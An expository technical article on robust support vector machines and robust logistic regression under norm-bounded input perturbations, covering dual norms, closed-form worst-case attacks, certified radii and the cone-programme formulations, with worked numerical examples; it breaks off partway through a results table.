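# Robust support vector machines and robust logistic regression under bounded input perturbations

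## Linear classifiers, margins and bounded perturbations

The support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression are two standard methods that use labelled examples to learn a linear rule for sorting inputs into two classes. In their ordinary form, both treat every recorded input as exact. Their robust versions allow each input to shift slightly, and training minimises the loss under the worst allowed shift. These shifts can represent measurement error or deliberate changes by an adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, mention spam senders, who alter their messages to evade filters.

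The data consist of N examples (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a vector of numerical features and the label y_i is +1 or -1. A linear classifier with weight vector w and intercept b predicts the label of an input x from the sign of the score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The inputs with score zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface called the decision boundary.

The margin of an example is its label times its score, m = y(w·x + b), and is positive when the prediction is right. For w = (3, -4), b = 2 and the input x = (3, 1) with label +1, the score is 9 - 4 + 2 = 7, and the margin is also 7. With label -1, the margin would be -7 and the prediction wrong. Some papers, including *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026), call m the "functional margin". The word "functional" helps distinguish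 m from a distance, since doubling w and b doubles m but does not move the boundary.

### Norms and the distance to the boundary

A norm measures the size of a vector. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For w = (3, -4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4.

The attack norm ||.|| measures a change δ to an input, and its dual norm ||w||_* measures the weights. The dual norm is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ||δ|| at most 1, which is the most that a change of size one can add to the score. For w = (3, 4) and an l1 attack norm, the score rises most when the whole change goes to the coordinate with the largest weight, which adds 4. Under l-infinity, every coordinate can move by 1 at the same time, which adds 3 + 4 = 7. In general, the dual of l1 is l-infinity,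 the dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w = (3, -4) | A change of size 1 that attains it | Distance from x = (3, 1) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 (l-infinity) | (0, -1) | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| l2 | 5 (l2) | (0.6, -0.8) | 7/5 = 1.4 |
| l-infinity | 7 (l1) | (1, -1) | 7/7 = 1 |

The last column follows from the dual norm. A change δ moves the score by at most ||δ|| times ||w||_*, so a correctly classified example with margin m can reach the boundary only if ||δ|| is at least m / ||w||_*. A change of exactly that size in the worst direction does reach it. This quotient is the geometric margin. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the same formula for every l_p norm. In the example, moving each coordinate by 1 takes (3, 1) to (2, 2), where the score is 6 - 8 + 2 = 0. Doubling w and b doubles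 both m and ||w||_*, so the geometric margin depends only on the boundary and the attack norm.

The attack norm is a modelling choice. An l-infinity limit allows tiny changes to every coordinate, while an l2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Zhao notes that neither perfectly models human perception. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) focuses on l-infinity on the grounds that practitioners use it most and theorists understand it less well than other norms.

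### The hinge loss, the logistic loss and the standard methods

An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - m), where m is the margin. The loss is zero when m is at least 1 and increases linearly as m falls below 1. A correct prediction with a margin between 0 and 1 therefore still has a positive loss.

Logistic regression models the probability that an example is positive as 1 / (1 + exp(-score)) (Tibshirani, 2013, *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*). With labels +1 and -1, the probability of the observed label is 1 / (1 + exp(-m)), where m is the margin, and its negative logarithm is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(-m)). The logistic loss is smooth and never reaches zero, whereas the hinge loss has a corner at m = 1, where it becomes zero. At margins of 3, 0 and -3, the hinge loss is 0, 1 and 4, and the logistic loss is about 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05. Both losses are convex, never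 increase as the margin grows, and grow without limit as it falls.

The oldest form of the SVM involves no loss at all. Suppose some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. Many others usually do too, and the hard-margin SVM is the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest example, or, as *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) defines the max-margin classifier, the one with the largest minimum distance to the data. Since rescaling w and b does not move the boundary, one can fix the smallest margin at 1. The smallest Euclidean distance is then 1 divided by the l2 norm of w, and making it large means making w short:

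minimise ½||w||_2² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

When no hyperplane separates the classes, these constraints have no solution. The soft-margin SVM puts a price on violations instead:

minimise ½||w||_2² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 - m_i).

A large C penalises violations heavily, while a small C favours short weight vectors. Deleting an example whose margin exceeds 1 at the optimum would leave the solution unchanged. The examples that determine the boundary are the support vectors.

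Regularised logistic regression has the same two parts, a loss and a term in the size of w:

minimise Σ_i log(1 + exp(-m_i)) + λ||w||_1, or the same with λ||w||_2² as the second term.

Without the second term, logistic regression on separable data has no finite solution, because scaling up a separating w lowers every loss.

A term of this kind, a constant times a norm of the weights, is called a norm penalty. Some methods penalise the square of the norm instead. Xu and colleagues point out that, for the SVM with an l2 penalty, the two versions are equivalent after adjusting the constant. The usual justification, from statistical learning theory, is that the penalty restricts the classifier's complexity and so limits the gap between training error and error on new data. Xu and colleagues proposed another justification, based on a theorem showing that, for one particular kind of perturbation,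 the norm penalty exactly equals the increase in training loss caused by the worst-case perturbation.

### Perturbations, robust error and min-max training

A norm-bounded perturbation replaces x by x + δ, where ||δ|| is at most a radius ε, and does not change the label. If the classifier misclassifies x + δ, that input is an adversarial example. The robust error of a classifier is the share of examples that it misclassifies under at least one perturbation of size at most ε. Because δ = 0 is always permitted, robust error is never lower than ordinary error. Robust error depends on both the norm and the radius. With ε = 1.2, the input (3, 1) above counts towards the robust error under an l-infinity attack, because its l-infinity distance to the boundary is 1, but not under an l2 attack, because its l2 distance is 1.4.

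*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) uses a related but weaker definition, in which a classifier is robust on an input when its prediction stays the same throughout the permitted region. A classifier can meet this condition and still be wrong everywhere in the region, in which case the example counts towards its robust error.

Training against perturbations means solving a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

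minimise over w and b: Σ_i max over ||δ_i|| ≤ ε of loss(y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)).

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation for a given classifier, and the outer minimization finds the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss. With the hinge loss, this problem is the robust SVM, and with the logistic loss, it is robust logistic regression. Either can also include a norm penalty, as the robust SVM of Nguyen and colleagues does. For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form, so no search is needed. For a neural network, it generally has no closed form, and practitioners approximate it with repeated gradient steps.

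To save notation, Nguyen and colleagues absorb the intercept b into w by giving every input an additional constant feature. This is nearly harmless in an ordinary classifier, but in a robust one the norm of w then includes b, as though a perturbation could also change the constant. Keeping the intercept separate avoids this.

The formula above gives every example its own allowance, and that is only one way to limit the perturbations:

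- Under an individual budget, every example may move by up to ε, independently of the others.
- Under a shared budget, the sizes of all the perturbations together may not exceed a total c.
- Under an average budget, the whole distribution of examples may move by up to ρ on average, and the probability mass at a single example may split and travel to several places.

The last of these is a Wasserstein ball, named after the Wasserstein (or earth-mover) distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Xu and colleagues call the individual budget "box-type" and object that it permits the worst case at many examples simultaneously. With N examples, the smallest box that contains a shared budget of c allows a total movement of N times c. Whether that is too pessimistic depends on the application. Someone who attacks a deployed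 classifier can alter each input without limiting how much they can alter the next, whereas measurement noise rarely pushes every example in its own worst direction.

### Two meanings of "robust"

The terms "robust SVM" and "robust logistic regression" also refer to methods from robust statistics, an older and quite different body of work. Tibshirani summarizes its aim as finding estimators that are not unduly affected by deviations from the model's assumptions. For a classifier, these deviations are mostly outliers and wrong labels in the training set.

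Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, attribute the ordinary SVM's sensitivity to outliers to the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, so a single badly misclassified example can move the boundary a long way. Capping the loss at 1 gives the ramp loss, which limits this effect but makes the training problem non-convex. Their variant discards a chosen share μ of the training examples as outliers. They measure robustness by the breakdown point, the largest amount of contamination under which the fitted classifier still carries information about the clean data. They prove that the breakdown point of their variant equals μ when the method's two parameters satisfy certain inequalities.

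For logistic regression, Tibshirani adds a separate shift to each example's score, which lets a mislabelled example move to the other class. An l1 penalty keeps most shifts at zero. In a simulation that flipped 30% of the labels of one class, the method raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%. Valdora and Yohai (2026), in *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles*, trace this line of work to the 1980s and contribute a new estimator. It applies a bounded loss to transformed responses and, for logistic regression, gives less weight to observations with unusual inputs.

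The ramp loss lowers the penalty on a badly misclassified example, while the worst-case hinge loss can raise it. An example with margin -10 has a hinge loss of 11, which the ramp loss cuts to 1. The worst-case hinge loss is at least 11, because the allowed perturbations include zero, and any allowed perturbation that reduces the margin makes it larger. An SVM trained on the worst-case loss therefore offers no protection against wrong labels and may be more sensitive to them than a standard SVM.

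Xu and colleagues distinguish the fields differently. They describe robust optimisation as constructive, because it converts an algorithm into a robust one, whereas robust statistics analyses the robustness of a given algorithm. The estimators just described fit that division poorly, since they were designed to be robust. A more reliable distinction is that robust optimisation deals with small changes to all the inputs, while robust statistics deals with gross errors in a few examples. Even within robust statistics, whether the ordinary SVM counts as robust depends on the measure used. Xu and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Christmann and Steinwart that many kernel classifiers, including the SVM, are robust in the sense that an infinitesimal contamination has a bounded effect. Kanamori and colleagues say that no convex loss gives a robust estimator when robustness is measured by the breakdown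 point.

### How two literatures met

The worst-case sense of "robust" comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematical programming that describes uncertainty as a set of possible values, without probabilities, and requires a solution that works for every value in the set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, trace the surge of interest in the field to work in the late 1990s by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and by El Ghaoui and colleagues. In 1997, El Ghaoui and Lebret linked robust optimisation to norm penalties by showing that least squares with worst-case errors in the data has the same solution as a penalised form of least squares.

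Robust methods for classification followed within a few years. In 2002, Lanckriet and colleagues chose the separating hyperplane that maximizes the worst-case probability of correct classification over all distributions with given class means and covariances. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola treated missing and uncertain inputs in 2006, and Trafalis and Gilbert published further robust classifiers in 2007. According to Xu and colleagues, this research gave each sample its own perturbation budget and had not tried to connect robustness with the norm penalty, a connection their theorem established.

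The second literature grew out of security and neural networks. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter credit the discovery of adversarial examples to two 2013 papers, one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Biggio and colleagues. They show a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When faint, carefully chosen noise is added, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The proposed remedy, which they attribute to a 2018 paper by Mądry and four co-authors, was to train the network to minimise the expected worst-case loss over small perturbations instead of the expected loss. This is the min-max problem of robust optimisation with a neural network in place of the linear rule.

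The two strands had overlapped earlier. Mądry and Kolter list forerunners from 2004 onwards, including a 2006 paper by Globerson and Roweis that Xu and colleagues also cite in their survey of robust classification, to support the example of the spam senders. The strands still use different terms. Nguyen and colleagues write of feature noise and uncertainty sets, while *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* uses the terms attacks and adversarial logistic regression, although both study a linear classifier whose training inputs may each move within a norm ball.

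## How the worst perturbation lowers the margin

Training against perturbations requires the highest loss over a whole ball of inputs, and for a linear classifier a single subtraction gives it. Let L be any loss that depends on the margin m and never increases as m grows, as with the hinge and logistic losses. Then

max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of L(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = L(m - ε||w||_*).

The quantity m - ε||w||_* is the robust margin. The derivation has three steps.

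1. Since w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, the margin after the perturbation is m + y(w·δ). The perturbation matters only through the single number w·δ, which depends on neither x nor b.
2. By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ can be as large as ε||w||_* and no larger. A norm ball that contains δ also contains -δ, so w·δ can also fall to -ε||w||_*. The label only determines which of these two extremes does the harm, and in both cases the smallest margin the attacker can reach is m - ε||w||_*.
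3. Because L never increases with the margin, the smallest margin gives the largest loss.

The loss enters only in the last step, so the same perturbation is worst for every non-increasing loss. It is also the same for every example with the same label. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) works through the calculation separately for the hinge and the logistic loss, for perturbations of the features that enter the last, linear layer of a neural network. If L is also convex, the worst-case loss is convex in w and b, because m is linear in them and the norm is convex. Robust training of a linear classifier is then still a convex problem.

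### The worst perturbation for each norm

The attack norm determines how an attacker should spend the allowance ε:

- Under l2, the best attack moves the input straight towards the boundary and beyond, along the weight vector: δ = -yε w / ||w||_2.
- Under l-infinity, every coordinate moves by the full ε, against the sign of its weight: δ_j = -yε sign(w_j).
- Under l1, the whole allowance goes to one coordinate k with the largest absolute weight: δ_k = -yε sign(w_k), and zero elsewhere.

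An ellipsoidal perturbation set suits features with unequal or correlated errors. It contains every δ with δᵀS⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where S is a positive definite matrix. The change of variables δ = S^(1/2)u turns the ellipsoid into an l2 ball and the weights into S^(1/2)w. The worst perturbation is -yε Sw / √(wᵀSw), which lowers the margin by ε√(wᵀSw).

The table applies these rules with ε = 0.5 to the earlier example, where w = (3, -4), b = 2, the input is (3, 1) and the label is +1. The ellipsoid has S = diag(4, 1), which lets the first feature move twice as far as the second.

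| Perturbation set | Worst δ | Loss of margin | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 ball | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 5 |
| l2 ball | (-0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| l-infinity ball | (-0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ellipsoid | (-0.83, 0.28) | 3.61 | 3.39 |

The worst perturbation is not always unique. Under l-infinity, a coordinate with zero weight can move anywhere in its interval without affecting the score. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* adopts the convention of leaving such coordinates unchanged. Under l1, the perturbation can be divided among coordinates that tie for the largest absolute weight.

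An attacker may also have a choice of norms. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) considers a classifier whose prediction stays fixed on both an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball. The convex hull of the two balls contains every weighted average of their points. If the classifier is linear, its prediction stays fixed there too, because the score at a weighted average of two points is the same weighted average of their scores. In the example, an l1 allowance of 1 can remove 4 from the margin and an l-infinity allowance of 0.5 can remove 3.5, so no weighted average of the two perturbations can remove more than 4.

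### Why the fast gradient sign method is exact here

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack on neural networks that needs little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Zhao explains that this step maximises a first-order approximation of the loss over the l-infinity ball, so it may miss the worst perturbation for a nonlinear model.

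Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method exact for logistic regression. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L(m) with respect to x is L'(m)yw. For the logistic loss, L'(m) is always negative, so the sign of the gradient is -y sign(w), which is the direction of the optimal l-infinity attack.

The method finds the worst perturbation even when its first-order approximation of the loss is very poor. For the earlier input (3, 1), with margin 7 and ε = 1, the worst perturbation lowers the margin to 0, where the logistic loss is 0.693. The approximation gives a loss of only 0.007, because the loss curve is almost flat at a margin of 7. The method still finds the right perturbation because the same perturbation maximizes any decreasing function of the margin.

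The hinge loss has zero gradient at a margin of 7, so the method would leave the input unchanged, even though the worst perturbation raises the loss from 0 to 1. Using the gradient of the score instead of the loss avoids this problem.

### Certified radius and robust error

A certified radius comes with a proof that no smaller perturbation changes the prediction. Zhao contrasts this with a failed attack, which may only mean that the search was too weak. For a linear classifier, the same calculation gives both the proof and a successful attack.

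The certified radius is the distance from the input to the boundary, since no smaller perturbation can bring the score to zero:

|w·x + b| / ||w||_*.

The distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary is its geometric margin. If the example is misclassified, any perturbation smaller than this distance leaves the prediction wrong, so robust error has to use the signed margin instead of the absolute score.

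The robust error also requires a convention for ties, where the score is exactly zero. If ties count as errors, an example counts towards the robust error when m ≤ ε||w||_*, or equivalently when its geometric margin is at most ε. This rule follows from the general formula because the loss that equals 1 for m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise is non-increasing. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses the matching strict inequality, m > ε||w||_*, to certify an example.

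The geometric margins of the examples are therefore enough to compute the robust error at every radius. If four examples have geometric margins of -0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the robust error is 25% at ε = 0, 50% at ε = 0.2 and 75% at ε = 0.5. The input (3, 1), whose l-infinity distance to the boundary is 1, counts as an error at ε = 1 but not at any smaller radius.

Steunou and colleagues apply the certificate to a linear classifier that receives a linear projection of the input, Wx. If the classifier has weights u on the projected features, its effective weights on the original input are Wᵀu, so the certified radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of Wᵀu. They argue that a sparse W reduces this norm and so enlarges the radius. The argument is incomplete because changing the projection also changes the margin, and the radius grows only if the margin falls by a smaller proportion than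 the norm.

### Many small weights

Under an l-infinity attack the relevant norm is l1, which sums the magnitudes of all the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if n weights have average magnitude a, the worst perturbation moves the score by εan. This shift grows in proportion to n, even though ε, the limit on the change to each feature, stays the same. Lecture notes from MIT also state that a weight vector with many coordinates usually has a large l1 norm.

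To separate the effect of dimension from the scale of the weights, suppose that w has an l2 norm of 1 and its n weights have equal magnitude. Each weight then has magnitude 1/√n, and the l1 norm is √n. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score change when each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random.

| Features | Size of each weight | l1 norm | Worst score change, ε = 0.01 | Typical random change |
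|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 features, the worst perturbation is a hundred times as damaging as random noise of the same l-infinity size, because random changes mostly cancel, while an attacker can make every change move the score in the same direction.

This can make a nearly perfect classifier nearly useless. Suppose that, in the last row, every feature has an average value of 0.005 in the direction of its class, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. No single feature is very informative, but the 10,000 together give an average margin of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An error requires the margin to fall five standard deviations below its average, which happens less than once in a million cases. An l-infinity attack with ε = 0.01 subtracts 1 from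 every margin, so the average becomes -0.5 and almost every prediction is wrong.

For weights of this form, the average geometric margin equals the signal per feature, whatever n is, so high dimension alone does not make the classifier vulnerable. If each feature carried an average signal of 0.02 instead of 0.005, the average margin would be 2, and almost every example would still be classified correctly under the attack. High dimension matters because it lets a classifier reach high accuracy from signals that are each smaller than ε.

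Goodfellow and colleagues found a large effect in real images too. Their logistic regression classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, misclassified 1.6% of unmodified images. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the sign attack raised the error to 99%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but they defend it on the grounds that the images are essentially black and white, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

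### Squared loss

The closed form changes when the loss can rise with the margin. In linear regression, the squared loss penalises a prediction for being too high as well as too low. Let r = w·x - t be the residual, the prediction minus the target t. A perturbation can add anything between -ε||w||_* and ε||w||_* to r, and the most harmful choice pushes r further from zero. The worst-case loss, as Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, write it, is

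(|r| + ε||w||_*)².

The worst perturbation increases the absolute residual by ε||w||_* before the residual is squared. The perturbation's direction depends on the sign of the residual, so two examples with the same label may have worst perturbations in opposite directions.

Putting the robust margin m - ε||w||_* into the squared loss (1 - m)² can understate the worst-case loss, because the squared loss is smallest at m = 1 and rises on both sides. Suppose that m = 3 and ε||w||_* = 1. The robust margin is 2, which gives a loss of 1, less than the unperturbed loss of 4. The worst perturbation raises the margin to 4, which gives a loss of 9.

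### Inputs with a limited range

Pixel values cannot go below black or above white, and a limit of this kind can make the worst perturbation in the norm ball impossible. Under l-infinity the correction is simple, because each coordinate can be treated on its own. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and stops at the end of the range. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives this clipped attack for a method that labels an input by its nearest stored example, where comparing two such examples under the l2 distance is a linear problem. If r_j is the distance that coordinate j can move in the harmful direction, the margin falls by

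Σ_j |w_j| min(ε, r_j).

This amount depends on the input, so one norm of w no longer serves for every example.

Under an l2 bound, clipping the unconstrained attack to the allowed input range is not always optimal. For example, suppose w = (3, -4), the input is (0.1, 0.5), the label is +1 and ε = 0.5, with both input coordinates restricted to [0, 1]. The unconstrained attack (-0.3, 0.4) would lower the margin by 2.5, but it makes the first input coordinate negative. Clipping changes the attack to (-0.1, 0.4), which lowers the margin by 1.9. The clipped attack's l2 norm is below 0.5, so its second component can increase to about 0.49, for a total reduction of about 2.26.

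*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes that the smallest perturbation that reaches a hyperplane within such a range has no analytical solution. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives algorithms that compute it exactly for l1, l2 and l-infinity, in time that grows as d log d in the number of features d. For l2, the solution is the weight vector scaled and clipped to the range, with the scale chosen so that the clipped perturbation just reaches the boundary. For l1, the attacker changes the coordinate with the largest absolute weight as far as the range allows, then moves to the next largest.

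When inputs have a limited range, sometimes no attack exists. With w = (3, -4) and b = 5, the lowest score on the unit square is 1, at the corner (0, 1), so every permitted input is classified as positive. The unconstrained formula still gives the input (0.1, 0.5) an l2 radius of only 3.3/5 = 0.66. That radius is a valid guarantee, since limiting the range can only remove attacks, but it understates the robustness. In the 2018 work on ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear neural networks, accounting for the range raised the certified lower bounds by 20% on average.

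### Several classes

With K classes, a linear classifier computes a score w_k·x + b_k for each class and predicts the highest. Write c for the correct class and j for a rival. A perturbation changes the gap between their scores by (w_c - w_j)·δ, so the binary derivation applies with w_c - w_j in place of w, and the gap can fall by exactly ε||w_c - w_j||_*. Hein and Andriushchenko show that the certified radius of a correctly classified input is the smallest ratio of gap to dual norm over all rivals:

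min over j ≠ c of ((w_c - w_j)·x + b_c - b_j) / ||w_c - w_j||_*.

The nearest rival in this sense need not be the class with the second-highest score, because the norms in the denominator differ.

Whether the worst-case loss also has a closed form depends on how the loss combines the rivals. The multiclass hinge loss depends only on the largest violation, so Shen and colleagues compute its worst case exactly by finding the worst perturbation for each rival and taking the maximum of the resulting losses. The cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, is the logarithm of 1 + Σ_j exp(score of j - score of c). Every rival contributes to this sum, but the attacker can choose only one δ, and a δ that raises one rival's score relative to c may lower another's. Choosing the worst perturbation separately for each rival therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case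 loss.

For example, suppose that three classes have equal scores, that w_j - w_c is (1, 0) for one rival and (-1, 0) for the other, and that ε = 1. The upper bound is log(1 + 2e) ≈ 1.86. No perturbation can raise both rivals' scores relative to class c, so the true maximum is lower, at log(1 + e + 1/e) ≈ 1.41.

Maximising the cross-entropy exactly can still miss an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a linear case with three classes, the input (0, -1) and an l2 radius of 0.8. The perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which leaves the prediction correct, while (-0.57, 0.57) changes it. Scores of 0 for the correct class and x₂ - x₁ and x₂ + x₁ for the other two reproduce this outcome. The perturbation (0, 0.8) raises both of the other scores from -1 to -0.2, which gives a loss of 0.97, but both stay below 0. The perturbation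 (-0.57, 0.57) raises one to 0.13 and leaves the other at -1, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.92. An attacker who wants a misclassification should instead compute the worst perturbation against each of the K - 1 incorrect classes and check whether any of them makes that class score higher than the correct one.

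## Robust support vector machines with a separate budget for each example

Putting the hinge loss into the closed form gives the robust SVM. Under an individual budget of ε, an example with margin m has a worst-case loss of

max(0, 1 - m + ε||w||_*).

This robust hinge loss is the ordinary hinge loss evaluated at the robust margin, m - ε||w||_*. It reaches zero at m = 1 + ε||w||_* instead of m = 1.

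Geometrically, each training input becomes a ball of radius ε. The ordinary hinge loss is zero when the input is on the correct side of the decision boundary and at least 1/||w||_* from it. The robust hinge loss is zero when this holds for the whole ball, so the ball's centre must be at least 1/||w||_* + ε from the boundary. If the whole ball is on the correct side but part of it is closer than 1/||w||_*, the example adds to the training loss but not to the robust error.

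The norm of w is inside the hinge, so the amount it adds to an example's loss depends on that example's margin. In the table, ε||w||_* is 0.5.

| Margin | Hinge loss | Robust hinge loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| -1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The first example has zero robust hinge loss because its margin is still 2.5 under the worst perturbation. An ordinary norm penalty is outside the sum over examples and does not depend on the margins. In the robust SVM, a small increase in the norm is penalized at a rate of ε times the number of examples with a positive robust hinge loss, and that number changes with the classifier.

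As a result, the robust SVM can increase the norm of the weights, which a norm penalty never does. Take a single feature, with a positive example at 1, a negative example at -1, and b = 0. For positive w, both robust margins are (1 - ε)w, so when ε is below 1 the loss reaches zero once w is at least 1/(1 - ε). This threshold is 1 at ε = 0, 2 at ε = 0.5 and 10 at ε = 0.9. When ε exceeds 1, the perturbation intervals around the two examples overlap and any non-zero weight increases the total loss, so the best classifier has w = 0 and ignores its input.

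### Linear and second-order cone programmes

With a slack variable ξ_i for the loss of each example, the robust SVM becomes

minimise r(w) + C Σ_i ξ_i subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) - ε||w||_* ≥ 1 - ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i,

where r(w) is an optional penalty. The norm appears in all N constraints, but one extra variable t can take its place, together with the single constraint ||w||_* ≤ t. Raising t above the norm only makes the other constraints harder to meet, so the substitution leaves the solution unchanged. The attack norm then determines the type of problem:

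- For an l-infinity attack, the l1 norm of w must not exceed t. Extra variables u_j with -u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j and Σ_j u_j ≤ t express this with linear constraints.
- For an l1 attack, the largest absolute weight must not exceed t, which means -t ≤ w_j ≤ t for every j.
- For an l2 attack, the pair (w, t) must lie in a second-order cone, the set of pairs in which t is at least the Euclidean length of w.

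The l-infinity and l1 versions are linear programmes if r is zero or a norm that linear constraints can express, such as the l1 norm. They are quadratic programmes if r(w) = ½||w||_2². The l2 version is a second-order cone programme. The ellipsoid version, which replaces ε||w||_* with ε_i||S_i^(1/2)w||_2, is also a second-order cone programme and needs a separate cone for each differently shaped ellipsoid. El Ghaoui (2002) notes in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* that known algorithms solve all these types of programme in polynomial time. He lists ellipsoids under quadratic programming because he treats separable data and gives all the ellipsoids the same shape, which allows the norm to move into the objective.

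A box can also be described more directly, by its corners. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, point out that a linear constraint holds throughout a convex hull exactly when it holds at the points that generate the hull. Imposing the constraint at each corner suits sets with few corners, but a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion. The l1 formulation replaces these corner constraints with 61 additional constraints for the entire training set.

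Some sets of perturbations, such as all the slight rotations of an image, have no convenient formula. For these, Shivaswamy and colleagues suggest drawing random points from the set and imposing an ordinary SVM constraint at each one. They cite a theorem that gives a sufficient number of draws. With 100 unknowns, about 93,000 draws are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that the solution has at most a 1% chance of violating the constraint at another point drawn the same way. An ordinary SVM solver can handle the sampled problem, but the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, and every uncertain example needs its own draws.

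In an ordinary SVM, w is a weighted sum of support vectors, which are training inputs. Shivaswamy and colleagues show that in the robust SVM, w is instead a weighted sum of worst-case points from the ellipsoids. An ordinary SVM trained on these points would therefore have the same solution, but no one can prepare such a data set in advance because the points depend on w.

### Why most versions keep a separate penalty

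Nearly all the earlier robust classifiers that Xu and colleagues survey add robustness to a penalised classifier, although a further penalty might seem redundant when the constraints already contain a norm of w.

One reason is that more than one classifier may minimize the robust loss. In the one-feature example with ε = 0.5, every w of at least 2 has zero loss. With more features, weight vectors with zero loss can also differ in direction, and the penalty selects the shortest of them.

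Uncertainty may also affect only some of the data. If an example is missing two of its 30 features, its ellipsoid extends only along those two, so its norm term restricts only their weights. A complete example has no norm term. Shivaswamy and colleagues keep an overall limit ||w||_2 ≤ W, which is equivalent to the usual penalty for a suitable choice of constants.

The two terms also have different purposes, and a single constant would have to serve both. The radius ε describes an error or an attack, and it can be set from knowledge of a measuring device or of what an attacker is able to change. The penalty limits overfitting, and practitioners usually tune it by cross-validation.

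### Interval data

The early robust classifiers differ mainly in what they assume about the uncertainty. Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, describes a 2003 technical report in which El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis place every measurement in an interval of its own. Feature j of example i has a half-width of ρσ_ij, where σ_ij is the relative size of the error and ρ scales all the errors together. Since each coordinate can move against the sign of its weight, the worst-case hinge loss is

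max(0, 1 - m_i + ρ Σ_j σ_ij|w_j|).

If every σ_ij is 1, this is the robust hinge loss for an l-infinity attack with ε = ρ. Unequal widths let the classifier rely more on precise measurements. With w = (3, -4) and half-widths of 0.5 and 0.1, the margin falls by 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, compared with 3.5 when both half-widths are 0.5.

Santosa also describes a model by Trafalis and Alwazzi that puts each input in a sphere and penalises the l1 norm of w. This is the robust SVM with an l2 attack. Santosa's own "robust SVM" does not protect against the worst case, because it reverses the sign of the norm term. Its constraint only has to hold at the most favourable point in the sphere, so noise makes training easier and a misclassified example can have zero loss.

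### Known class means and covariances

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) presents the minimax probability machine, which models uncertainty about each class instead of each example. The machine minimises the worst-case probability of misclassification, given only the mean and covariance matrix of each class.

With class means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariance matrices Γ₊ and Γ₋, El Ghaoui gives the resulting cone programme:

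minimise ||Γ₊^(1/2)w||_2 + ||Γ₋^(1/2)w||_2 subject to w·(μ₊ - μ₋) = 1.

Geometrically, an ellipsoid grows around each mean until the two ellipsoids touch, and the boundary passes between them at the point of contact. If they touch at radius κ, the worst-case error is 1/(1 + κ²), or about 11% for κ = 2.87. The method uses no hinge loss, and individual examples affect the boundary only through the estimated means and covariances.

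El Ghaoui compares guaranteed accuracy with test accuracy on five standard data sets. The figures below are all for linear classifiers.

| Data set | Guaranteed accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy of an ordinary SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
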